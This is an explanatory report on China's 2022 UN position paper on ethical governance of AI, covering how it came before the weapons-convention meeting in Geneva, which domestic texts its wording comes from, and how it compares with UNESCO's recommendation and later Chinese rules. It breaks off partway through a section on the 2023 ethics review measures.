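# China's November 2022 UN position paper on strengthening ethical governance of artificial intelligence

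## What the paper is and how it came before the UN

The Chinese government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence* is a short statement of how states should govern the ethics of AI. China submitted it on 16 November 2022 to a UN-hosted meeting in Geneva on a conventional weapons treaty. China asks governments to write ethical rules for AI, hold developers to them, supervise how people use the finished systems, and cooperate across borders. Most of the paper is about civilian issues, such as data quality, biased algorithms, privacy, and public education.

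A position paper records a government's view and binds no one, including the government that issues it. No other state signed this one, and it is not a Chinese law. Nearly every demand begins "Governments should", which includes China's own government, but the demands come with no deadlines, no duty to report and no body to check on progress. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, labels the paper "enacted", but that is a database category, not a legal status. AGORA's machine-written summary is also misleading when it describes the paper as "prohibiting" unlawful uses of AI. The Chinese government is asking other governments, and by implication itself, to prohibit them.

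### The treaty and its consensus rule

The treaty is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which opened for signature in 1981. Its five protocols so far restrict particular weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. One covers incendiary weapons and another covers blinding lasers. The convention has 128 parties, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). China is a party to the convention and all five protocols. The parties meet every year in Geneva and hold a larger review conference every five years.

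They decide by consensus, so a single delegation can block a decision. In recent years this has mattered most for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. States began debating them under the CCW in 2013, and a group of governmental experts has led the work since 2017. Boulanin writes in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, that the underlying question from the start was whether such weapons require new binding rules, such as a sixth protocol. States still disagreed on this in 2022.

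China submitted its text as a working paper, which needs nobody's consent. For the 2025 meeting, UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, told states to send working papers to the treaty's support unit as Word files, preferably a week ahead. A UN document number on such a paper shows only that a state submitted it, not that other states agree with it.

### Submission and publication

Ambassador Zbigniew Czech of Poland chaired the 2022 meeting, which ran from 16 to 18 November at the Palais des Nations. UNODA lists the Chinese paper as CCW/MSP/2022/WP.1. The only other working paper on its list dealt with incendiary weapons and came from six states, including Austria and Mexico. China spoke eleventh in the general debate on the first day, between Pakistan and New Zealand, according to the speakers' list in *Statements from the 2022 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* by the disarmament group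 Reaching Critical Will.

Li Song, China's ambassador for disarmament affairs, introduced the paper. Xinhua (2022), the state news agency, quoted Li as calling AI the most representative disruptive technology. Li said it promised society great benefits, but its uncertain effects could cause problems worldwide and even raise "fundamental ethical concerns".

The Foreign Ministry's website dates the text 17 November, a day after the submission, and AGORA follows that date. On the 17th the ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, also commented on the paper at the daily press briefing. Mao said that AI was beginning to affect politics, the economy, military affairs and society in all countries, and that its abuse could damage ethical norms and legal systems. Wang (2022), in *Paper calls for ethical governance of artificial intelligence*, reported the remarks for China Daily. Mao also promised that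 China would use the Global Development Initiative and the Global Security Initiative, two of President Xi Jinping's foreign-policy programmes, to deal with the challenges of AI. Global Times' *China calls for strengthening AI ethical governance at Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* also reported the remark that China wanted governance plans "with a broad consensus". All three outlets are Chinese state or party media, so they are good evidence of what officials said but don't show how the paper was received in Geneva.

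### Layout and introduction

The text has two parts. The first contains introductory comments and a paragraph of general aims. In that paragraph, China commits itself to "a community with a shared future for mankind", its standard phrase for the international order it wants, and to a people-centered approach. "People-centered" is the official English translation of *yi ren wei ben*, the principle that AI should serve human well-being.

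The second part refers to an earlier Chinese paper on military AI and then sets out fourteen demands in four groups: four each on regulation, research and development, and utilization, and two on international cooperation. An appeal to the international community to reach an agreement on AI ethics follows. All fourteen demands are addressed to governments, even those on research and development, under which governments should require developers to do certain things. Without the introductory comments, the paper is less than a thousand words long.

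AGORA's copy omits those comments and Xinhua's summary does not identify them, so it is unclear whether they mention human rights and fundamental freedoms. The operative text does not use either phrase. Its closest wording is "the legitimate rights and interests of all groups", along with passages on privacy and on the public's right to know and take part.

Officials' remarks give some idea of the missing lines. A statement that Xinhua attributes to Li, on making AI safe, reliable and controllable, matches the paper almost word for word, so Li was probably speaking from the text. Li's sentence on disruptive technology is not in the operative part and may well come from the opening. A week later Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, used nearly the same phrase in an approving newspaper article, *China responsible on AI ethical governance* (Zeng 2022). Mao's warning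 about ethical norms and legal systems could also come from the opening. The remarks that the press quoted from Li and Mao do not mention human rights, but this is weak evidence about the text because spokespeople choose what to repeat.

### Why a weapons forum

Arms-control delegates do not usually deal with privacy and biased data, and the member states of another UN body, UNESCO, had adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI a year earlier, with China among them. China explains its choice of forum by referring to an earlier paper, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which Li presented to the CCW's Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. That paper names ethics, along with strategic security and rules on governance, as an area where military AI carries long-term risks.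 China told the conference that countries should obey humanitarian law and observe ethical norms when they develop AI weapons, as SCMP's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare, China tells UN weapons review* reported. The 2022 paper recalls the appeal to observe "national or regional ethical norms" and then makes its own points "in this connection". This suggests that it was meant to complete the appeal by describing the ethical rules that governments ought to have.

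Between the two papers, China also submitted its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) to the expert group on autonomous weapons. It opens with a section on military AI in general and repeats the 2021 paper's statement that the security governance of AI is "a common challenge for mankind". Boulanin groups it with proposals that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest but do not expressly demand a treaty. The ethics paper was therefore China's third on AI to the CCW in under a year, and delegates would have recognised it as part of a series.

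The paper still has little connection with weapons. In the operative text, the word "military" occurs only in the title of the 2021 paper, and none of the fourteen demands mentions armed forces. The demand closest to the CCW's concerns, that AI should always remain under human control, applies to research and development bodies in general. China does not ask the CCW to do anything, and the closing appeal for an international agreement names no forum for negotiating it.

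The way the Foreign Ministry divides its work probably explains the choice of venue as much as the argument does. The ministry files the paper under its Department of Arms Control, on a page headed *Artificial Intelligence Issues*. The paper is the oldest of the seven documents there. Judging by their titles, only one of the six later ones is about military AI; the rest include a global governance initiative, an action plan on capacity-building and a programme of "AI+" cooperation. So the department that handles weapons treaties also handles much of China's general diplomacy on AI, and its ambassador was attending the CCW meeting anyway. This explanation is an inference from the filing; neither Li nor Mao gave a reason for the choice of venue in the remarks that the press reported.

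### What the meeting decided

Procedure took up much of the delegates' attention. Russia and Cuba raised points of order during the opening debate. In *Procedural tyranny continues at the CCW*, an editorial for Reaching Critical Will, Acheson (2022) writes that the treaty body's members had gone from negotiating protocols to arguing for hours over whether to cite a document number. Russia again objected to any discussion of incendiary weapons. It also succeeded in limiting the expert group on autonomous weapons to ten days of meetings in 2023, although the majority had wanted twenty.

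Acheson, who campaigns for bans on these weapons, lays most of the blame on one delegation. Boulanin's more measured account of the expert group's year suggests the same. At the March session, a few weeks after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, delegations spent the first two of five days discussing whether and how they could meet, until the chair made the session informal. In July Russia, with occasional support from Cuba and India, took up much of the time with rules of procedure. The group did adopt a report, but by then it had lost most of the language in the chair's first draft. The version that reached the November meeting still recommended that states "intensify" their consideration of the proposals in 2023.

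No recorded response to China's paper from another party has come to light.

### The paper's later life in the CCW

China cited the paper in the CCW again in 2025. The parties had cut that year's annual meeting to one day with no general debate, leaving states to submit working papers instead, according to the UN's official report (2025). They scheduled the Seventh Review Conference for 16 to 20 November 2026, though it seemed hard to find a delegation willing to chair it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* (2025).

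China's written contribution is dated 27 November 2025, after the deadline. In it, the Chinese government (2025) describes both the 2021 and 2022 papers as "putting forward China's proposals for regulating the Military Applications of AI". This overstates how much the 2022 paper deals with military AI, but the same paragraph of the contribution does reuse some of that paper's terms. China applies "people centered" and "AI for good" to armed forces and asks that military AI help to maintain peace, comply with humanitarian law and keep collateral casualties low.

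China's description of the ethics paper as a contribution on military AI perhaps shouldn't be given much weight, since it comes in a passage listing China's past contributions to the CCW, where a long list looks better than a short one. Seven months earlier, China had sent the UN General Assembly a document devoted entirely to military AI, *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*. Its summary of China's record goes from the 2021 paper to a 2023 initiative without mentioning the ethics paper. It also calls for respect for human dignity and human rights in the military use of AI, wording that the operative text of the 2022 paper lacks.

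In October 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs stated that the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) was the most appropriate forum for discussing autonomous weapons, and that China would support negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". It said states should first agree on working characterisations of the weapons and on the scope of the rules. The Chinese government also promised to actively support preparations for the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, and called on all parties to use the conference to review how they had implemented the convention.

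The conference opened on 16 November 2026 and had to decide whether to start negotiations on autonomous weapons, and whether the result should be legally binding. Campaigners counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia, according to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. But the conference worked by consensus, so a majority was not enough. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon it had become a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed able to explain. At about two on Saturday morning, delegates were considering a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including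 prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by half past three.

The parties adopted a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) noted that the decision leaves open whether any future measures will be legally binding. Boulanin quotes the expert group's mandate for 2022, which was already to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", so in four years the parties had moved from "possible measures" to "an instrument".

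China barely appears in these accounts. Løvold attributes the outcome to Russia and the United States and does not describe a Chinese position, and neither Løvold nor Edwards reports a Chinese submission. The mandate postpones the question of binding force, which is compatible with China's stated wish to wait for mature conditions but does not show that China worked for the mandate. The mandate covers only autonomous weapons, and neither Løvold nor Edwards connects it with the 2022 ethics paper.

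## What the paper asks of regulators, developers and users, and where the wording comes from

China told the other CCW parties that it based its demands on "its own policies and practices" and on useful international experience. Most of the wording in the first three groups of demands has a counterpart in one of four earlier Chinese texts: the 2021 military paper and three domestic documents, two on AI ethics and one on research ethics in general. Zeng, a member of the committee that wrote the two on AI ethics, listed all three domestic documents in November 2022 as part of the Chinese experience behind the paper.

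### The three domestic documents

The Ministry of Science and Technology set up an expert committee on AI governance in February 2019, as Shen reported in *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines for the first time*. Four months later the committee, named the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence, issued its *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), or the 2019 Principles. The eight short paragraphs cover harmony, fairness, inclusion, privacy, controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration and agile governance.

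In September 2021 the same committee set these out in detail in the 2021 Norms, which AGORA lists as the Chinese central government's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Article 3 contains six basic requirements: to advance human well-being, promote fairness, protect privacy, keep AI controllable and trustworthy, strengthen accountability and improve ethical literacy. Articles 5 to 22 add eighteen specific requirements. Five cover management (making policy and law, allocating resources and supervising), four cover research and development, four cover supply (producing, operating and selling AI products) and five cover use. Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the German think tank Merics, told Shen that the Norms were the government's first specification on AI ethics and that it had previously issued only high-level principles. The Norms specify neither enforcement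 nor punishments, according to a note accompanying CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University.

The *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2022) have much more authority. The General Office of the CCP Central Committee and the General Office of the State Council issued them and told all regions and departments to carry them out. They cover all of science and technology but single out life sciences, medicine and AI. Xinhua's *Sci-tech ethics guideline to effectively prevent risks* (2022) called them China's first national guideline of the kind. They also require some organisations that work on AI to set up ethics review committees. The English translation applies this requirement to organisations working on AI "or" on ethically sensitive research. The Chinese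 text, 新华社's *中共中央办公厅 国务院办公厅印发《关于加强科技伦理治理的意见》* (2022), has no "or" and seems to require both conditions, which would make the duty narrower.

*China's Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Development in an Emergent Community of Practice* (2022) traces Chinese policy in this field to a fairly stable group of officials, academics and companies, led by government actors. If the same people keep writing the documents, that would help explain why the same phrases recur in them.

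### Regulation

The first demand on governments is to "give priority to ethics". This is the "ethics first" of the 2022 Opinions, which means building ethical requirements into research from the start and concentrating on prevention. Governments should also establish accountability mechanisms, which the committee had called for in 2019 and again in Article 3 of the Norms. They should respond promptly to ethical concerns, a duty also found in Article 6 of the Norms. China's diplomats added that these concerns might arise "at home and abroad".

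The position paper says governments should clarify the "responsibilities and power boundaries of AI-related entities", a phrase that comes from Article 7 of the 2021 Norms but changed its meaning in the paper. Article 7 is about management activities. The committee wanted to limit the power of the people who make and enforce AI policy, and it prohibited them from misusing that power against the rights of individuals and organisations. The paper omits this ban. "AI-related entities" could still include regulators, though delegates in Geneva would more naturally have thought of companies and laboratories. Article 7 also lists privacy, freedom, dignity and safety, among other things, while the paper refers only generally to legitimate rights and interests.

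The paper also says governments should support research on AI ethics and law, write guidelines, and set up ways of reviewing and supervising the ethics of science and technology. All of this is in the Opinions. The accompanying demand for more capacity to assess and manage AI security goes back to the 2019 Principles.

On risk, China drew mainly on Article 8 of the Norms, which has the same sequence of risk awareness, identification of potential risks, an "effective early warning mechanism" and better capacity to deal with problems. The paper's advice to "bear in mind worst-case scenarios" is probably a free translation of *dixian siwei*, literally "bottom-line thinking", a set phrase for preparing for the worst outcome that appears in both Article 8 and the Opinions.

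The same demand includes agile governance, meaning that governments adjust rules quickly as a technology and its risks change. It was the last of the 2019 Principles and reappears in both later domestic documents. "Tiered and categorized management" means regulating AI systems more or less strictly by level of risk and type of use. None of the three domestic documents contains the phrase, but China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had used "tiered and categorized regulation" in the 2021 military paper. The Opinions contain a similar measure, a list of high-risk research activities that organisations must register and whose ethics reviews need a second expert check. The position paper has no such list and does not define the tiers, so each government could decide how many to use.

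The remaining demand on regulators, that they build ethical systems suited to "national conditions", also follows the Opinions.

### Research and development

This part of the paper follows its source, the Norms, most closely. The four demands correspond to Articles 10 to 13, in nearly the same order, and the data-quality sentence is little changed.

| | 2021 Norms, Article 11 | The paper |
|---|---|---|
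| Who must act | Anyone engaged in AI research and development | Governments, by requiring it of research and development entities |
| Stages of handling data | Collection, storage, use, processing, transmission, provision, disclosure, etc. | Collection, storage, utilization, etc. |
| Rules to follow | Data-related laws, standards and norms | Data security regulations, ethics, relevant laws and standards |
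| Qualities to improve | Completeness, timeliness, consistency, normativeness, accuracy | Completeness, timeliness, consistency, normalization, accuracy |

The two lists give five qualities in the same order, which can hardly be a coincidence. The one difference between them disappears in Chinese. The ministry's announcement of the Norms, 科技部's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), uses *guifanxing*, which means conformity to a standard, and either English word could translate it. The drafters shortened the list of stages, but the "etc." presumably covers the rest.

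The demand on bias follows Article 13 of the Norms just as closely. The paper asks developers to strengthen ethics review of data collection and algorithm development, take account of diverse needs, and avoid bias in data and algorithms. It also asks them to strive for "universality", where the Norms have *puhuixing*, the quality of benefiting everyone widely. The usual English translation is "inclusivity", whereas "universality" sounds like a claim about universal values.

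Article 12 lists six things that AI should gradually become: verifiable, auditable, supervisable, traceable, predictable and trustworthy. The paper lists all of these except "auditable", although the word appears in the 2019 Principles, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019). The omission would matter if China meant to drop outside inspection, but a translator may have merged two similar Chinese words into "verifiable". The paper also leaves out Article 12's call for AI systems that are resilient and resist interference.

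Under the demand based on Article 10, governments should "require" developers to incorporate ethics "voluntarily", which seems contradictory. The problem is probably the English wording. The corresponding word in the Norms is *zhudong*, which means "on one's own initiative", and a government can reasonably require a laboratory to look for ethical problems without waiting for an inspector.

Article 10 of the Norms ends with a ban on AI research that violates ethics, which China replaced with two other clauses in the position paper. Developers should keep AI "always under the control of humans", which comes from Article 3, and should "avoid premature use of technologies that may cause serious consequences". The second clause repeats the 2021 military paper almost word for word. In that paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs was writing about weapons and presumably meant casualties and escalation.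 For civilian AI, the clause could apply to anything from a faulty medical device to a very advanced general system. It is the closest the position paper comes to a rule on when to hold a technology back, but the paper does not explain what makes use premature or who decides that it no longer is.

### Use

China calls on governments to prohibit uses of AI that "run counter to laws, regulations, ethics and standards", a list taken from Article 20 of the Norms. Unlawful uses are already banned, so the clause mainly adds a ban on uses that violate "ethics and standards". Many standards are voluntary, and a government that followed the demand literally would have to make them enforceable. Article 20 also forbids endangering national security, public safety and safety at work, but China did not repeat this in Geneva.

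The same demand combines Article 15 of the Norms, on monitoring the quality of AI products, with Article 17, on emergency mechanisms and compensation for losses. The next demand, on evaluating products before use, follows Article 18, and its call for "institutionalized training" on AI ethics comes from the Opinions. The paper also says staff should understand the "functions, features, limitations" of the technology. Article 16 of the Norms has similar wording, but it covers what suppliers must make clear to their users.

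On personal data, the paper says governments should "improve the mechanism for revoking personal data authorization", that is, make it easier for people to withdraw permission to use their data. China took this wording from the Chinese text of the 2019 Principles, 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会's *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019). The Norms mention a right to consent but not withdrawing consent. Both 2019 English versions of the Principles have "authorization and revocation mechanisms", which suggests two things to improve. The Chinese allows that reading, but the paper's English refers only to the right to withdraw, which is more specific and more useful to an individual. It is probably the most concrete protection for individuals in the paper.

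The last demand in this group, on public education, draws on the 2022 Opinions but goes further in one respect. The Opinions guarantee a right to know only to research participants, and encourage "reasonable participation" by the public. In the paper, the public as a whole has "rights of knowledge and meaningful participation". The change from "reasonable" to "meaningful" may be a translator's choice, but translation is less likely to explain why the right to know now covers the whole public.

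### From persons and companies to governments

The committee addressed the Norms to individuals, companies and other organisations involved in AI, including those that manage it. In Geneva, China had to address other states instead because it was speaking at a treaty meeting, and this changed the content as well as the grammar.

The position paper made the demands stronger in one way. The Norms set no penalty for developers who ignore them, whereas the paper says governments "should require" the same conduct, which implies that a body with legal power will enforce it. Governments that followed the paper seriously would turn a voluntary code into regulation. But the paper doesn't say how they should do this, and a government could claim to have "required" data quality by publishing a guideline much like the Norms.

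The other effect was to drop provisions about the people and companies that supply and use AI. The Norms have separate chapters on supply and use, with duties for the companies that sell AI and for those who buy and operate it. The paper has one group of demands on "utilization" and none on supply. Two of the four supply articles, on quality and on emergencies, appear in the paper as tasks for governments. The other two, Article 14 on fair competition and Article 16 on the rights of users, are missing, as is Article 21, under which users should report security flaws and gaps in the law.

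### What China left out

Article 16 of the 2021 Norms requires suppliers to tell users clearly that a product contains AI, to identify what it can and cannot do, and to give them a simple way to choose or leave the AI mode. The paper's general right of the public to know is weaker because it doesn't oblige a company to tell a particular customer anything. Article 14 forbids companies to disrupt competition through monopolies over data or platforms, which the 2019 Principles also warned against. Shen connected the Norms with Beijing's campaign at the time to rein in its large technology companies, which may be why China saw no reason to raise such monopolies with other states.

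The most important omission comes from Article 3, where the committee gave people the right to choose whether to accept an AI service, to withdraw from an interaction with AI at any time, and to suspend an AI system at any time. The article then concludes that AI must always remain under human control. China kept that conclusion but dropped the three rights that made it concrete. It also dropped the article's next item, that human beings are the ultimately responsible party.

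The English version in AGORA has "meaningful human control", a phrase familiar from the debate on autonomous weapons, and Zeng used it when describing the paper. CSET's translation has only "under human control", but this is not a further omission, because the Chinese text published by 科技部, the science ministry, has no word for "meaningful".

The Norms call for respect for *renquan*, the ordinary Chinese term for human rights. The 2019 Principles use *renlei quanyi*, which is closer to "the rights and interests of humanity", though both English translations use "human rights". The paper's demands are closer to the older, vaguer wording, but its introductory comments do seem to mention human rights. China Justice Observer's *China Submits Position Paper on Regulating AI’s Military Applications* (2022), whose headline gets the paper's subject wrong, lists as its first highlight a warning that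 the misuse of AI may undermine human dignity and equality and violate human rights. So China probably named human rights among the things at risk, but did not ask governments to respect them in any of the fourteen demands.

China omitted the 2022 Opinions' punishments from the position paper. Under the Opinions, authorities can stop a project, recover its funding, withdraw honours and professional qualifications, and bar offenders from publicly funded research for a time. Party members also face Party discipline, and suspected crimes go to the courts. The paper also omits Party leadership. In one sentence, the Opinions call for both the Party's "centralized and unified leadership" over science and technology and governance with many participants working together. The paper keeps only the second part, as "wide participation and cooperative governance".

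### Human control and accountability without the details

If a bank's AI system wrongly turns down a loan applicant, a human would be answerable for the result under the Norms, and the bank should have told the applicant that it used AI and offered a simple way to opt out. Under the paper, the government should have had the system evaluated beforehand, should monitor its quality and should have compensation measures ready, but no particular party owes the applicant an explanation or money.

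"Human control" is equally open to interpretation. The human could be an engineer who can retrain the system, an employee who can overrule it, a customer who can refuse it or an official who can order it off the market. All of these arrangements fit the wording, but they protect different people. The paper also gives no test of whether control is real, such as how quickly a person must be able to intervene or how much that person must understand. Similarly, it calls for accountability mechanisms without naming a liable party or a remedy.

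The Norms are not precise either. They give "humans" the right to suspend an AI system, which taken literally would let any passenger halt a driverless train. They also hold humans ultimately responsible without specifying whether the developer, the seller or the operator should pay. China's position paper offers less guidance without these clauses, but the Norms never contained a working liability regime for it to leave out.

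A defender of the paper can answer that a short statement for many legal systems should leave such matters to national law. Countries differ on who pays for a defective product and which courts hear the case, and the paper does tell governments to clarify responsibilities and write laws. Zeng made a similar argument, writing that countries differ in history, culture, political system and stage of AI development, and must adapt their practices accordingly. This explains well why the paper contains no penalties, competition rules or references to the Party.

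That explanation works less well for the omission of the rights in Article 3 and of human responsibility, which are principles rather than legal mechanisms and would each have taken only a line. China had also already presented two of these principles to the same treaty's parties. In the 2021 military paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that relevant weapon systems must be under human control, that efforts must be made to ensure "human suspension at any time", and that states should regard the human as "the final subject of responsibility". China has therefore described human control more specifically for weapons than for civilian AI.

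China has not given up the principle of human responsibility since then. Its April 2025 submission to the UN, titled in English *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security by the Application* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), again names the human as the final subject of responsibility, and the Chinese original uses the same phrase as Article 3 of the Norms. Perhaps the ethics paper's reference to the 2021 paper was meant to cover the point, but the 2021 paper is about weapons and does not help the loan applicant.

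## How the paper compares with UNESCO's recommendation and with Chinese rules made since

A week after China submitted the paper, Zeng wrote that its values and principles were "consistent with UNESCO's recommendations on AI Ethics". Zeng belonged to the groups that wrote the 2021 Norms and the UNESCO text, so knew the material well but was not a neutral judge. The claim could mean only that nothing in the paper contradicts what UNESCO's members agreed, which is an easy test to meet, or that the paper contains the same commitments, which is much harder to show.

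### The UNESCO Recommendation

The member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on 23 November 2021, and China was among them. The *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2022) recommends that states apply its provisions "on a voluntary basis", so it is no more binding than China's paper. However, 193 states agreed to it, and it is many times longer.

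UNESCO's recommendation begins with four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity, and peaceful and just societies. Ten principles follow, including proportionality, privacy, human oversight and transparency. The longest part sets out what governments should do in eleven policy areas.

UNESCO's recommendation refers to international human rights law throughout. The preamble lists the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the main treaties that followed it, and any limit on rights must be lawful, reasonable, necessary and proportionate. Under paragraph 65, governments should take account of local customs and religious traditions, but "with due regard to the precedence and universality of human rights". According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), Iran and Russia tried to delete the reference to precedence,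 but the other delegations kept it. China's paper calls on governments to build ethical systems suited to their "national conditions" and does not rank human rights above those conditions.

UNESCO's Director-General appointed Zeng to the group of 24 experts who wrote the first draft of the recommendation, and Zeng later represented China in the talks between governments, according to *Supporting the Implementation of UNESCO Recommendation on AI Ethics* (2022), published by the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which Zeng directs. The rapporteur's report names Russia, Iran, Britain, Singapore, Japan and others as asking for their concerns to go on record, but it never mentions China, so China seems to have recorded no reservation there. It may still have objected to particular passages, because the report attributes many proposals only to "some Member States".

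The operative part of the paper does not name UNESCO and refers only generally to international experience and norms. The introductory comments may have been closer to the UNESCO text. When presenting the paper, Li Song mentioned "fundamental ethical concerns", a phrase that also appears in UNESCO's preamble, and both texts use it after referring to AI's benefits. The phrase may have come from UNESCO, but it is common enough that this is only a guess.

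### Human oversight

Under paragraph 35 of the Recommendation, states should make sure they can always attribute responsibility for an AI system to a person or an existing legal entity, such as a company. Paragraph 68 adds that AI systems should not have legal personality. Japan wanted the rapporteur to note that states should keep this question open because there was no international consensus on it.

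UNESCO's members also agreed that people should make the final decision where the effects are hard to reverse or where lives are at stake. They agreed that, "as a rule", people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. This wording leaves room for exceptions, but the text does not list any.

Taken literally, the Chinese government's demand that AI "always" remain under human control is stricter than UNESCO's wording, which allows people to hand over control in limited contexts if they choose to. But the paper does not mention life-and-death or irreversible decisions, and it does not specify who is accountable for the result.

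If a bank's AI system wrongly turns down a loan applicant, paragraph 38 of the UNESCO Recommendation says the bank should disclose that it used AI, and the applicant should be able to learn the reasons and put the case to a member of staff who can correct the decision. The Chinese paper has no such procedure. It goes further than the Recommendation in one respect, by referring to the public's "rights of knowledge". UNESCO's negotiators had agreed to remove the word "rights" from the passages on access to information and on telling people about algorithmic processing.

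Some Chinese rules already went further than the paper when China submitted it. Since March 2022, online services that recommend content by algorithm have had to let users switch off personalised recommendations and to explain the basic logic of their algorithms, according to the law firm Han Kun's overview of Chinese AI regulation, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026). They also may not use customers' habits to charge unreasonably different prices. The switch resembles the right to leave an AI interaction in the 2021 Norms, but users can enforce it only against this kind of service.

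The most relevant newer rules are the trial measures on AI ethics review that ten government departments released in April 2026. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) announced them, and Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) includes an unofficial English translation. Reviewers must examine whether users can "control, guide, and intervene in" a system's basic operation, and whether developers keep logs detailed enough to trace what happened at each stage. These requirements make "human control" more specific than it is in the paper. However, a committee applies them during development, and they give users no claim if a system has no off switch. The measures also do not reserve life-and-death decisions for people, and instead require a second review of highly autonomous systems.

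### Data and surveillance

The two texts largely agree on ordinary data protection. Both call for privacy, data security and better training data. The Recommendation calls for people to be able to access and erase their data, while the Chinese paper calls for making it easier to withdraw permission. The Recommendation goes further by calling for "effective independent oversight" of those who hold the data.

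The two documents differ on surveillance. Paragraph 26 of the Recommendation reads, "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". The operative part of China's paper has no equivalent. Its closest provisions are that governments should prohibit uses of AI that violate laws or ethics and oppose "illegal collection and utilization of personal information". A government could therefore run a surveillance programme authorised by national law and still claim to follow the paper, unless it read "ethics" very broadly.

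UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence also addresses states as both regulators and users of AI. It says governments should assess the AI systems they run and prohibit any that would violate their human rights obligations. China's paper treats governments almost entirely as regulators of other people's AI. One possible exception is the clause on following international or regional norms for handling personal information, which could apply to a ministry's own databases.

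China's support for the UNESCO sentence surprised AI ethicists worldwide, according to Biometric Update's *AI ethics keeps getting more complex and surprising*. South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* describes the guidelines as "quite the opposite" of Chinese practice. The newspaper cited a report by Comparitech, a British research firm, which found that China had the world's largest surveillance system and 16 of the 20 most heavily surveilled cities.

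These figures only partly support the objection, because they show how much surveillance there is but not how much of it relies on AI or what the authorities do with the results. Other states were also open to the charge. Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that UNESCO's members included "countries" known to use AI for such surveillance. Gabriela Ramos, who spoke for UNESCO on the guidelines, did not name any of them.

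Zeng's article does not address surveillance, but its account of Chinese data law could be used in a reply on the subject. It presents that law as well developed, citing the Personal Information Protection Law and the Data Security Law, both from 2021, and the Supreme People's Court's provisions on facial recognition. Zeng describes the court's provisions as a practice that China could share with the world. Judging by their title, they cover civil cases, so they are more useful to a resident in a dispute with a property company than to someone the police have filmed.

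The Personal Information Protection Law applies to state bodies, which must stay within their legal powers and collect no more than their duties require. But they do not need a person's consent when the processing is necessary for those duties, and they do not have to give notice when doing so would impede those duties. Cameras and identification equipment in public places must be necessary for public security and have conspicuous signs. At least on paper, these rules limit how the state watches people, whereas the UNESCO sentence is about whether it should do so on a mass scale at all.

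China's defenders could also argue that the UNESCO sentence is voluntary and defines neither "social scoring" nor "mass surveillance", so any government can describe its own cameras as ordinary policing. This is a fair answer to the charge that China broke a promise, but it does not explain why China left the point out a year later. The omission alone is weak evidence of motive, because such a short paper had to leave out most of what UNESCO's members had agreed.

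The 2026 measures have not filled the gap. Reviewers must check that a project protects private data, but neither the review criteria nor the list of projects that need a second review mentions surveillance. The measures cover research and development, so they probably would not apply to a police force that buys a finished system. The list does include systems that can influence public opinion or mobilise society, and risks to "public order", like risks to human dignity, bring a project under review. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a translation of an earlier draft, describes one aim as preventing AI from undermining "the Communist Party-led social order". That is CSET's interpretation, but the list partly supports it, since it treats AI that can mobilise the public as high-risk without including AI used for surveillance.

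### Ethics review

The main tool in UNESCO's recommendation is the "ethical impact assessment", in which a government or company identifies an AI system's benefits and risks, particularly for human rights, vulnerable people, workers and the environment, and plans how to prevent harm. Developers should test systems that may threaten human rights before putting them on the market. Governments should set up a procedure for assessments, above all by public authorities, with outside review, citizen participation and, "where appropriate", publication. Russia thought UNESCO was going too far and wanted it to help with assessments only on request. The agreed text offers that help to "interested Member States".

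China's paper calls for "review and regulation mechanisms" without specifying how they would work. Chinese rules made since then specify who reviews a project, what the reviewers look for and what happens if the project fails the review.

#### The 2023 measures

The first set of rules, the trial measures for science and technology ethics review (*科技伦理审查办法（试行）*), covers every field of research. The Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued it in September 2023 and published it in October. One of the nine was the science and technology commission of the Central Military Commission, which runs China's armed forces.

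Research needs a review if it involves human participants or laboratory animals. Research that uses people's personal data counts as involving human participants, so the requirement covers a good deal of AI work. Other projects need a review if they may endanger health, the environment, public order or sustainable development.

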